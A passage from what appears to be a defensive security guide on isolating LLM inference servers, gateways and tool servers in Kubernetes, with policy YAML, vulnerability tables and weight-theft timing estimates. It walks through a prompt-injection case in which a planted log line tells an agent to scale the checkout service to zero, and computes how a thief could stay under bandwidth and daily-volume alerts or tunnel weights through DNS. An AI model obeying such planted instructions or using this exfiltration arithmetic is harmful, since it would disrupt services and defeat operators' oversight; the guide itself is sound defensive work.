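| May 2025 | NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Internal messages | 0.18.2 |
| June 2025 | Modular's Max Server | Internal messages | Patched |
| March 2026 | SGLang | Image generation, separate encoders | 0.5.10 |
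| May 2026 | SGLang | Scheduler for image generation | None at publication |
| May 2026 | TensorRT-LLM | Multi-process server, shared memory handles | 1.2 |
| July 2026 | SGLang | Backup system for models split by expert | None at publication |
| August 2026 | LMDeploy | Separate prefill and decode | 0.16.0 |

The PyNcclPipe flaw shows why a server's own settings are not enough. Operators could set a private address for the service with the `--kv-ip` option. According to *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, the service listened on all addresses anyway because PyTorch used the setting only for outgoing connections. A network policy on the pod would still have kept other pods out.

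OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2026) describes a milder flaw, also fixed in 0.8.5. Outsiders could slow the server down or receive internal data that was of little use to them. The port was random, so an administrator could not write a rule for that port alone.

Oligo counts the V0 engine's flaw as fixed because vLLM made a newer engine the default. However, OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) records that the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine and advised its users to run it on a secure network. Version 0.9 with the old engine switched back on, for example, would still have the flaw.

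SGLang has had the most security trouble in 2026. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) that the maintainers did not respond while it was preparing the notice. Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more unpatched flaws. If a server has no API keys, one of these flaws lets anyone who can reach it copy all its model weights. Both times, CERT/CC advised users to segment their networks until a patch arrived.

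Restricting incoming connections wouldn't have stopped all of these attacks. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) describes a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference server, that let an attacker make the server connect to the attacker's machine and accept what it received without checking it. An egress rule that allows connections only to known pods blocks that connection.

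### Policies for a serving group

A serving group is the set of pods that run one copy of a model together, including its prefill and decode servers if they are separate. The following policy lets the members of one group reach each other on any port and look up names, and allows nothing else:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: chat-70b-internal
  namespace: inference
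spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {serving-group: chat-70b}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {serving-group: chat-70b}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {serving-group: chat-70b}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
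    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

A second policy opens the public port on the one pod that takes requests:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: chat-70b-requests
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {serving-group: chat-70b, role: head}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
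        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: operations}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: monitoring}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9090}
```

Some ports used within the group are random, so the internal policy lists none, which allows them all. This adds little risk, since an intruder who controls one member can probably take over the others through ports that must be open anyway. The September 2026 version of vLLM's *Security* treats a Ray cluster as a single trust domain. By default, the head process copies nearly all its environment variables to the workers, including any passwords or access tokens, so operators should not give it credentials that the workers are not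 allowed to see.

A NetworkPolicy cannot select "pods with the same group label as this one", so each group needs its own copy of both policies, which a template can generate. Only the deployment pipeline should be able to create pods in `inference`, since any pod with a group's label joins that group. On EKS, administrators should also test whether the rules apply, because they may not cover pods outside a Deployment, and multi-node servers often don't belong to one.

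vLLM publishes its metrics on port 8000 along with everything else, and a NetworkPolicy cannot admit the monitoring pods to a single page. The example therefore assumes a small proxy container in the head pod, which serves only the metrics page on port 9090. Kubernetes' own health checks need no rule because they come from the pod's node.

The gateway rule is still necessary with an API key, because vLLM's key protects only certain paths on the port. Without the key, a caller can still run the model through other paths, pause it or, on some servers, change its weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) reports that in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 a caller could also bypass the key on the protected paths. With the policy in place, only the gateway can attempt any of this, provided it forwards only approved paths.

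The gateway may still forward a harmful request. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a flaw that could let a malformed image trigger code execution on versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1. An agent could pass on such an image from a web page, and the port rule would let it through. Updating the server promptly fixes the flaw, while the egress rules limit what an intruder could contact after a break-in.

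A request may also contain an image's address instead of the image itself, and the server then tries to fetch it. A caller could use this to make the server contact internal services or the cloud metadata server. The policy blocks most such addresses, but the server can still reach itself and its own group. vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` option can limit the addresses further. Since the server has no internet access, clients have to include images in their requests.

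When tenants share a server, one may learn about another's prompts from response times. vLLM reuses cached work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, so the answer starts sooner. In research that vLLM cites, this time difference distinguished cached from uncached beginnings almost perfectly, even when they were only 8 tokens long. Network policies don't prevent this, because both tenants' requests are permitted. Adding a different secret value to each tenant's requests, which vLLM calls a cache salt, stops tenants from sharing cached work.

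### Loading weights without opening egress

By default, vLLM can download a model from Hugging Face when it starts, but the policy above blocks the download. Moving the download to an init container doesn't help, because a rule that lets the init container download weights also gives the server internet access for as long as the pod runs.

Other ways of loading weights need less access:

| Method | Network access the server needs | Main drawback |
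|---|---|---|
| Put the weights in a container image | None, because the node downloads the image | Very large images, and a new one for each model version |
| Copy the weights to each node's disk | None | Someone has to keep the copies up to date |
| Mount a shared file system | Usually none, because the node makes the connection | Slower starts if many servers read at once |
| Download from a model store inside the cluster | One egress rule, usually with a credential | The server can contact the store as long as it runs |

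vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends downloading a model before the server starts, either to the same path on every node or to a shared file system. This also means that the server doesn't need a Hugging Face token. For most clusters the shared file system seems the best choice. At 10 Gbit/s a server can read 140 GB in just under two minutes. Some storage drivers run a helper container in the pod, however, and the pod then needs an egress rule for the storage service.

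A separate job in its own namespace can download new models. It needs internet access but no access to users' requests. It should compare each file's checksum with a trusted value and write the files to a volume that the inference servers mount read-only.

Some older weight files use pickle, a format that could let a malicious model run code when the server loads it. One of SGLang's July flaws came from falling back to pickle. The safetensors format avoids this problem because it holds only data. vLLM also loads files from its cache directory without checking their integrity, and some of these files can contain code, so pods from different trust zones shouldn't share that directory.

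### Traffic that bypasses the policies

Fast connections between GPUs often bypass network policy enforcement. Some administrators run inference pods on the host network for speed or to simplify a multi-node setup. This usually exempts the pods from ordinary network policies and opens vLLM's internal ports on the node's address. A firewall on the node can protect such a server, but turning off host networking is better where possible.

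Many GPU clusters use an add-on such as Multus to give pods a secondary network interface on a faster network. The standard NetworkPolicy normally covers only a pod's main interface. An operator can move vLLM's internal traffic to the fast network by setting `VLLM_HOST_IP` to an address there. Any internal service that listens on all addresses is then open to every pod on that network, even though the NetworkPolicy still protects the main interface.

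MultiNetworkPolicy, a separate Kubernetes object type, applies similar rules to secondary interfaces. It works only if the cluster runs a component that enforces it for the type of interface in use. Otherwise, the API server may accept rules that block nothing, as it may with ordinary policies when the network plugin doesn't support them. Administrators who can't use MultiNetworkPolicy can give each serving group or tenant its own secondary network.

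Remote direct memory access (RDMA) is harder to control. It lets a network adapter read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system for each transfer. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA connects the adapter directly to GPU memory and also bypasses the CPU. The kernel never processes these packets, so neither the network plugin's kernel filters nor MultiNetworkPolicy can block them.

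When vLLM transfers a KV cache, the handshake on port 5600 normally uses TCP, and the data may follow over RDMA. A network policy can therefore prevent two correctly working servers from starting a transfer, but it can't restrict an intruder who controls a pod with access to an RDMA adapter and skips the handshake. RDMA's own memory keys are a weak substitute for a firewall because they are only 32 bits long and are sent unencrypted.

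An operator can tell which path a multi-node server uses from the logs of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. With detailed logging on, lines with `NET/Socket` indicate ordinary TCP, and lines with `NET/IB/GDRDMA` indicate GPUDirect RDMA. Policies can filter the TCP traffic on the pod's main interface but can't filter the RDMA traffic.

RDMA needs controls outside Kubernetes' network policies:

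- **Dedicated nodes.** If GPU nodes run only inference pods and essential system pods, an intruder elsewhere in the cluster has no RDMA adapter to use. Kubernetes can keep other pods away with a taint, a mark on a node that repels pods unless they declare that they tolerate it. Anyone who can create a pod can add that declaration, so an admission rule should limit who may use it.
- **Device access.** Only pods that need RDMA should be able to request the adapter. vLLM's sample Kubernetes configuration for GPUDirect RDMA asks for permission to lock memory but not for a privileged container. Its Docker example for InfiniBand mentions `--privileged`, which gives a container almost complete control of the node and is a poor setting to copy.
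- **Fabric partitions.** InfiniBand, a type of network often used for RDMA, can divide its machines into partitions. Adapters reject packets from partitions to which they don't belong. On Ethernet, separate virtual networks and access lists on the switches do a similar job.

Partitions work best when a whole node belongs to one tenant or serving group. Pods that share an adapter may share its partition, unless the operator splits the adapter into virtual adapters with separate settings. It is difficult to reconfigure the fabric whenever Kubernetes moves a pod, so operators usually assign groups of nodes to partitions in advance.

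NVIDIA's GB-series machines can also connect GPUs on different nodes through NVLink, a direct GPU link that doesn't use the pod network. The simplest protection is to keep a linked set of machines within one trust zone.

None of these measures encrypts the data, and the vLLM project warns that isolation alone doesn't satisfy rules that require encryption in transit. A network plugin can encrypt internal messages sent between nodes over TCP, with some loss of speed, but it can't encrypt RDMA traffic. Isolation may be enough for a single company with its own GPU nodes, but a company that rents part of a shared fabric needs to know how its provider separates customers.

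### How long it takes to steal a model

An intruder who controls an inference server can read the model's weights from memory. The weights are large, unlike a password, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data may leave the server.

The 140 GB model is 1,120 Gbit. The next table shows how long it takes to send at different speeds, both at full size and compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A thief could compress it on the server first, usually with only a modest loss of quality.

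| Outgoing speed | 140 GB | 35 GB, after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3 days |

A low limit is practical because the model's normal output is text. If a server writes 2,000 tokens per second across all users, and each token takes 250 bytes to send, most of it formatting, the server sends 500,000 bytes per second, or 4 Mbit/s. A limit of 10 Mbit/s leaves room for busy periods, but a thief could use the spare 6 Mbit/s or so without slowing down users' answers. Stealing the full model at that speed would take 52 hours.

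The delay is useful only if someone notices the theft in the meantime. Monitoring the daily total may detect theft better than monitoring the transfer speed at any moment. The server normally sends about 43 GB a day, so with an alert at 60 GB, a thief could take about 17 GB a day without triggering it. At that rate, stealing the full model would take more than eight days, and stealing the compressed version would take about two.

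The limit has to apply close to the server. A company with 1,000 such servers sends 500 MB of normal output per second, so a limit at its internet connection would have to allow at least that rate, which is enough to send 140 GB in under five minutes. Some network plugins can limit a single pod through the annotation `kubernetes.io/egress-bandwidth`. This suits a server that runs in one pod, because nearly all its outgoing traffic is replies to the gateway. In a multi-node group, the same limit would also severely slow internal TCP traffic, so the operator would have to limit replies at the gateway instead, with a separate allowance for each model.

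In the example cluster, an inference server can't connect to the internet, so stolen weights would have to leave through the gateway's replies or through DNS. Each DNS lookup can carry about 140 bytes of hidden data, so the full model would need about a billion lookups, which would take more than 11 days at 1,000 per second. That much DNS traffic should be easy to notice. A server with local weights that runs in a single pod often needs no DNS, in which case the administrator can remove the rule that allows it.

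Bandwidth limits don't prevent the theft of small secrets. The credentials that Sharma and Sedai's attacker took from an inference pod would pass through even a 1 Mbit/s limit in a fraction of a second. If stolen credentials give access to the storage where the company keeps its model weights, the attacker can download the weights from there and avoid the inference server's limit.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the secure environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until a thief who had compromised much of the system would still find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. The accompanying report lists the limits alongside measures such as requiring two people to authorise access, all meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

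Those measures were part of ASL-3, a level of safeguards under the company's voluntary safety policy at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since had a new major version in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 in July. The 2025 documents are therefore good evidence that a leading laboratory considered bandwidth limits practical, but weaker evidence of Anthropic's current commitments.

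## Routing calls through gateways and proving who is calling

Network policies make the gateway the agents' only route to models and tools, but they can't check what a request contains. The gateway reads each request, so it can check which model an agent requests, which tool it calls and the arguments it supplies.

### A harmful call over permitted connections

Suppose an attacker who can write to a payment system's logs adds a line telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the `checkout` service to zero copies. That would take the service offline. Podala Narasimha works through this attack on paper. If the model obeys, the runtime sends the gateway a call like this:

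```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "k8s_scale",
    "arguments": {"namespace": "prod-payments", "deployment": "checkout", "replicas": 0}
  }
}
```

The call needs connections from the agent to the gateway, from the gateway to the tool server, and from the tool server to the API server. The connection table permits all three, and a harmless request for five copies would use the same ones.

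| Control | What it checks | Result for `replicas: 0` |
|---|---|---|
| Network policies | Addresses and ports | Allowed |
| Gateway rule on tool names | Whether this agent may use `k8s_scale` | Allowed |
| Gateway rule on arguments | The number of copies | Blocked |
| Tool server's API permissions | Whether its account may scale services here | Allowed |
| Admission rule at the API server | The number of copies | Blocked |

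Podala Narasimha deliberately enforces the same limit in two places. The gateway can link each call to a user and session, while the API server's rule still applies if someone steals a token and bypasses the gateway. As printed, though, the sample admission rule would miss this call. It matches only service accounts in the `agents` namespace, and the tool server's account is in `tools`, so an administrator has to add that namespace. The rule also accepts an object with no copy count, and Kubernetes may omit a count of zero from a scale request, so the administrator should test the rule with a real request to scale to zero.

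Rules on arguments catch only the harm that someone anticipated. A request for one copy passes both rules but could cripple a service that normally runs forty. An admission rule can compare the new count with the old one and reject any cut of more than half. An agent could still halve the count repeatedly, so the gateway should also limit how often the agent may call the tool.

An agent that can contact a tool server directly can bypass the gateway's checks. If the tool server leaves authorisation to the gateway, it will use its credentials for any caller that can reach it. Calls to a tool server inside the agent's own pod also bypass the gateway. MCP allows a program to start a tool server as a local process and exchange messages with it without a network connection, so a network policy cannot filter them.

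### What a gateway can check

The open-source proxy agentgateway first validates the caller's token and then checks access to the tool server and its tools, according to agentgateway's *Tool access*. Administrators write the rules in CEL, a small expression language that Kubernetes also uses for admission rules. This one lets invoice agents search the logs:

```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
  rules:
  - '"invoice-agent" in jwt.roles && mcp.tool.name == "search_logs"'
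```

The gateway also removes forbidden tools from the list it returns to the agent, so their descriptions never reach the model. But agentgateway's *MCP authorization* warns that `mcpAuthorization` rules cannot read a call's arguments. To block `replicas: 0`, an administrator needs a separate authorisation policy on the route, which can read them.

In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, a program that evaluates access rules. The sample policy compares `replicas` with the number 0. If the tool server also accepts the text `"0"`, an attacker could send that to evade the check, so the gateway should reject arguments of the wrong type.

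The design gives the gateway several other jobs:

- It records a hash of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, and quarantines the server if the description changes. This would catch the third-party server that rewrites its description months after approval.
- It ties each human approval of a risky call to one exact set of arguments and lets the approval expire, so an agent can't reuse it for another call.
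- It limits the rate of calls. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops, such as an agent restarting a service over and over, the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker.
- It exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tool server then allows only what both may do, so a user can't get an agent to open records that the user isn't allowed to see.

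### Policies for the gateway and tool servers

This policy works alongside the default deny in `gateway` and the earlier rule that admits agent runtimes:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway
  namespace: gateway
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: gateway}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.40.0.0/28}
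    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9443}
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: operations}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: monitoring}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9090}
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: agent-runtime}
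    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: inference}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: head}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {zone: tools}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
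      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

The address range belongs to the load balancer that forwards users' tasks. Some load balancers keep the user's address or replace it with a node's, so an administrator should check which source address the gateway receives before writing this rule. Calls to outside model providers need another egress rule.

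In `tools`, all servers can share one ingress policy, but each needs its own egress policy. These two cover the log search server:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: callers
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
      podSelector:
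        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: operations}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: monitoring}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9090}
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: log-search
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector:
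    matchLabels: {app: log-search}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: operations}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: log-store}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 3100}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
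    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

With a default deny in place, an intruder in the log search server can contact the log store and DNS but not the API server, the sandboxes or other tool servers. The other servers get equally short lists:

| Tool server | Destinations besides DNS | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| `log-search` | Log store | Read-only login |
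| `sandbox-manager` | API server, sandboxes | Account that may request sandboxes |
| `k8s-scaler` | API server | Account that may change copy counts in named namespaces |
| `pull-requests` | A code host outside the cluster | Token that may open pull requests |

The last server would need a new entry in the connection table, from tools to outside.

Each tool server should run in its own pod. The examples in agentgateway's documentation start a tool server inside the gateway with `npx`, which downloads and runs a JavaScript package. This is convenient for a trial, but the tool server then shares the gateway's address and can open any connection the gateway is allowed to.

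### One gateway or several

Current products encourage a single gateway. Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents agentgateway as a proxy for tool calls, messages between agents, model requests and ordinary API traffic. According to the foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026), Agent Router, called Envoy AI Gateway until September 2026, also serves both models and tools and keeps provider credentials behind the gateway. A single gateway is easier to operate, but it puts largely unrelated credentials in one place.

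| Gateway | Who can contact it | What it holds | What a takeover would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| For users | The outside world | Users' login tokens | Tasks and answers to read or alter |
| For models | Agents | Keys for outside providers, the text of prompts | Every prompt, and the ability to steer agents with false replies |
| For tools | Agents | Access to every tool server, users' exchanged tokens | Any tool call, without a check on its arguments |
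| Combined | The outside world and agents | All of these | All of these |

An attacker from the internet who takes over a combined gateway can call the tool servers immediately. With three separate gateways, the attacker would first have to take over the user gateway, an agent runtime and the tool gateway. An attacker who took over only the user gateway could still send agents malicious tasks, but the tool gateway would check the resulting calls.

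An organisation can run three copies of the same gateway product with different credentials and network policies, but one flaw might then expose all three. If it can manage only two gateways, it should separate the one for tools, which usually needs no inbound or outbound external connections. An intruder in that gateway could read a database through a tool but would have no direct way to send the data out.

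### Proving who is calling

The `callers` policy identifies the gateway by its label and address, but neither proves who is calling. Anyone who can create pods in the `gateway` namespace can give them that label. Kubernetes reuses addresses, so a node with an out-of-date filter may briefly treat a new pod as the gateway pod that previously had its address. An attacker may also forge an address, as the models in AISI's test did.

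A workload identity is a cryptographic credential that proves which service is calling. SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, gives each service a name such as `spiffe://example.org/ns/gateway/sa/gateway`. This contains a trust domain (the organisation or cluster that vouches for the name), a namespace and a service account. SPIRE, the usual software for issuing SPIFFE certificates, works roughly as follows:

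1. An administrator registers which pods may have which name, usually by namespace and service account.
2. A SPIRE agent on each node proves to the central SPIRE server which node it is on.
3. A program in a pod asks the agent for a certificate over a local socket. The agent learns from the kernel which process is asking and from the kubelet which pod that process belongs to.
4. If the pod matches a registered entry, the server signs a certificate containing the name. The certificate expires soon, often within an hour, and the agent renews it.

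The program can obtain the certificate without a stored password. Mutual TLS requires both sides to present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key, whereas in ordinary TLS, which protects most websites, only the server does so. An attacker therefore can't impersonate the gateway just by copying its address or label.

The next rule names the permitted callers of the log search server. It is for Istio, which issues SPIFFE identities of its own and writes them without the `spiffe://` prefix:

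```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: log-search-callers
  namespace: tools
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: log-search}
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/gateway/sa/gateway"]
    to:
    - operation:
        ports: ["8080"]
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/operations/sa/monitoring"]
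    to:
    - operation:
        ports: ["9090"]
```

Solo.io, which sells a version of Istio, points out in *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30* that identities based on service accounts can't distinguish two pods with the same account. Each tool server therefore needs its own account. A hijacked agent still presents a genuine certificate, so the gateway also has to check what the agent requests. The tool server receives the gateway's certificate rather than the agent's, so the request has to carry a token with information about the agent and user.

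### Service meshes and the hidden port

A service mesh is a set of proxies that encrypt connections between pods and check certificates, so developers don't have to add these functions to every program. Istio, one of the most common meshes, can run in two ways.

With sidecars, each pod gets a second container running a proxy called Envoy, and the pod's traffic passes through it. Envoy can check identities and the contents of HTTP requests, but every pod needs memory for its own copy.

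Istio's ambient mode replaces sidecars with a shared proxy on each node, called ztunnel, which encrypts connections and checks identities for all enrolled pods there. According to Istio's *Layer 4 Networking & mTLS with Ztunnel*, ztunnel doesn't read the pods' HTTP traffic, so rules about HTTP methods or paths need a waypoint, an additional proxy for selected services. Istio's *Fast, Secure, and Simple*, which announced that ambient mode was ready for general use in version 1.24, presents this split as a way to adopt a mesh gradually. However, an intruder who takes over ztunnel can use the identities of all the enrolled pods on its node, whereas a sidecar holds only one pod's identity.

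Ambient mode can break network policies that worked before. When the gateway calls the log search server on port 8080, ztunnel sends the connection through an encrypted tunnel to port 15008 on the server's pod. Istio's *Ambient and Kubernetes NetworkPolicy* explains that the network plugin filters traffic outside the pod, before ztunnel restores the original port. The `callers` policy doesn't allow port 15008, so the plugin blocks the connection.

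The administrator has to add port 15008 to the ingress rules in `tools` and to the gateway's egress rule for tool servers. The guide for Big Bang, a US defence software platform, requires both the application port and 15008. If a waypoint handles the calls, policies must allow traffic from the gateway to the waypoint and from the waypoint to the tool server.

Once port 15008 is open, network policies can no longer distinguish between ports inside the tunnel. The monitoring pods, previously limited to port 9090, could also call the tool server on 8080. The Red Hat issue *Test Ambient Mesh with Network Policies securing applications* describes port restrictions as useless in this situation. The network policy still limits which pods can connect, but restoring the port limit requires a mesh rule such as `log-search-callers`.

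Health checks can also fail, because ambient mode gives checks from the node the source address 169.254.7.127, which some network plugins block under a default-deny policy. An ingress rule allowing that address fixes this, and clusters that use IPv6 also need a rule for the equivalent IPv6 address.

### Does a mesh make network policy unnecessary?

A mesh identifies callers more reliably than a network policy and encrypts their traffic, so a second set of rules may seem redundant. But the two cover different traffic:

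| | Network policy | Istio in ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | On the node, outside the pod | In ztunnel, using redirection rules inside the pod, and in waypoints |
| How it recognises a caller | By address | By certificate |
| What it covers | TCP, UDP and SCTP, incoming and outgoing | TCP connections to enrolled pods |
| What it misses | Request contents, most host-network pods | Most UDP traffic, pods outside the mesh, most connections to other destinations |
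| How an intruder might bypass it | Create a pod with a trusted label, or take over a host-network pod | Call a pod directly instead of through its waypoint, or take over a node |

The redirection rules are a weak way to contain hostile code. Tetrate, a company that sells Istio products, shows that the rules sit within the pod's own network environment, so a container with permission to change network settings could remove them. An enrolled server in strict mode would still reject the unencrypted connection that followed, but a database outside the mesh might accept it. Because the mesh mainly protects servers from callers, a sandbox needs a separate control that blocks its outbound connections.

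Mesh software has also had faults that weakened its rules, and Istio's change notes for version 1.31 list fixes for several. In some multi-cluster systems, incoming traffic skipped the waypoints, so authorisation rules didn't apply. Another fault could pair a pod with a different pod's network environment and send its traffic under the wrong identity. Solo.io's notes for an earlier release, *1.29.1*, describe an Envoy flaw that could let a request with repeated headers bypass a rule. A default-deny network policy doesn't depend on this code, so it would still have blocked connections between pods with no permitted route.

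The claim is therefore wrong for an agent platform. The mesh is the more optional of the two, since a company with one cluster could do without it if its gateway and tool servers check certificates themselves. A mesh becomes more useful as a company adds services and clusters, or where a contract requires encryption everywhere.

### Red Hat's tests on Kagenti

Red Hat's two-week trial of Kagenti in January 2026 combined agents with workload identities and an ambient mesh. It used an early version, 0.2.0-alpha.19, and two agent frameworks, Goose and BeeAI. Kagenti automatically added two helper containers to each agent's pod. One fetched and renewed a SPIFFE certificate, and the other registered the agent with Keycloak, a login server, so that the agent could obtain short-lived tokens instead of using stored API keys.

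Istio refused unencrypted traffic to the agents' namespace and admitted callers only from that namespace and three system namespaces. When Red Hat tested a call from an unauthorised namespace, Istio reset the connection before any HTTP exchange. The namespace list may not have caused the reset, because if the test pod was outside the mesh, the ban on unencrypted traffic would have blocked it anyway. Repeating the test from a pod inside the mesh but in an unauthorised namespace would show whether the list itself blocks callers.

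Each agent had its own identity, but the rules admitted whole namespaces, so they also admitted any other enrolled pod in the same namespace as an agent. Naming service accounts in the rules, as `log-search-callers` does, would close that gap. A rule limiting callers to the HTTP methods GET and POST had no effect, because ztunnel doesn't read HTTP and there was no waypoint to enforce it.

Other problems lay outside the mesh. Goose had no server for messages between agents, so Red Hat wrote a 325-line wrapper, which started a new process for each request and stored sessions in unprotected files. The equivalent BeeAI agent took 40 lines and did neither. Records of the agents' activity disappeared without an error, first because the agents sent them to the wrong port and then because a filter discarded them. Red Hat also had to configure the agents' addresses by hand. Version 0.2.0-alpha.21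 has since added agent discovery and signed descriptions of what each agent offers.

Red Hat considers Kagenti ready for production with single agents but not for coordinating several. The trial is better evidence that Kagenti isn't ready to coordinate several agents than that it is ready for single ones, because it included no tool servers and no attempt to steal or misuse an identity.

### agentgateway and Istio

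Solo.io created agentgateway and donated it to the Linux Foundation, where it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in June 2026. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.6 can restrict connections by destination address, port or TLS host name. It also changes several defaults. For example, if an outside content filter fails while checking a streamed reply, the gateway now rejects the content unless an administrator chooses otherwise. Operators should repeat their access tests after upgrading.

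Istio's support for agentgateway is newer. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Istio, announced it as experimental in March. Istio 1.30, released in May, supported agentgateway only at the edge of the mesh and came with a warning to expect rough edges. Istio 1.31, released on 31 August, added support for it as a waypoint and fixed a fault that made agentgateway connect without encryption to servers that have sidecars.

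Istio's agentgateway support is off unless an administrator sets `PILOT_ENABLE_AGENTGATEWAY`. According to Istio's *Use agentgateway*, Istio configures the proxy only through the Kubernetes Gateway API, a standard set of objects for routing traffic that doesn't include Istio's own AuthorizationPolicy. Solo.io confirms in *Policies*, the guide to its commercial edition, that agentgateway waypoints don't yet support AuthorizationPolicy, and it advises against using these waypoints in production.

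An administrator who replaces an Envoy waypoint with agentgateway could lose the rules on HTTP methods and paths, even though ztunnel still checks identities. For now, it is safer to run agentgateway as an ordinary gateway with its own rules and keep Envoy for the waypoints.

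## Controlling connections that leave the cluster

Some parts of the example cluster need to contact outside services. The gateway calls hosted models, the `pull-requests` tool server calls a code host, and a separate job downloads new model weights. Developers refer to these services by hostname, but a standard NetworkPolicy can specify destinations outside the cluster only by IP address range.

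Suppose an administrator looks up the IP addresses for a model provider's name and writes a rule that allows connections to them. If the provider later moves the service to different addresses, the gateway's calls will fail. A rule that allows the provider's whole address range would keep working, but on a large cloud that range may include servers that anyone, including an attacker, can rent.

A domain-name policy lets the administrator identify a destination by its domain name instead of its IP address. Kubernetes has no stable standard for such rules. Its developers have proposed a `DomainNames` field for egress rules in ClusterNetworkPolicy, but Cilium and the main cloud providers each have their own version.

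### From a name to an address

Suppose the gateway calls Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models, at `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`. On Cilium, and in much the same way in AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode*, a domain-name policy handles the call as follows:

1. The gateway sends a DNS query for the name, and the network plugin redirects it to a DNS proxy on the node.
2. The proxy compares the name with the list in the policy and refuses the query if the name isn't there.
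3. The proxy forwards a permitted query to the cluster's DNS server, which asks an outside resolver. The answer might be 203.0.113.20, valid for 60 seconds.
4. The plugin records the name, the address and its lifetime, and adds the address to the permitted destinations in the node's kernel.
5. The gateway opens a connection to 203.0.113.20 on port 443. The kernel finds the address in its table and lets the packets through.
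6. After 60 seconds the record expires, and the gateway has to look up the name again before it opens another connection.

Step 5 checks only an address and a port. Most weaknesses of domain-name policies come from this, because an address does not reliably identify a domain name.

According to Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, when one pod receives an address for a name, every other pod on the node whose policy allows that name can also connect to that address.

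### Data leaks through DNS

Podala Narasimha's sample policy for Cilium lets agents connect only to the DNS server, the gateway and one Bedrock endpoint. Its DNS rule is much looser:

```yaml
rules:
  dns: [{matchPattern: "*"}]
```

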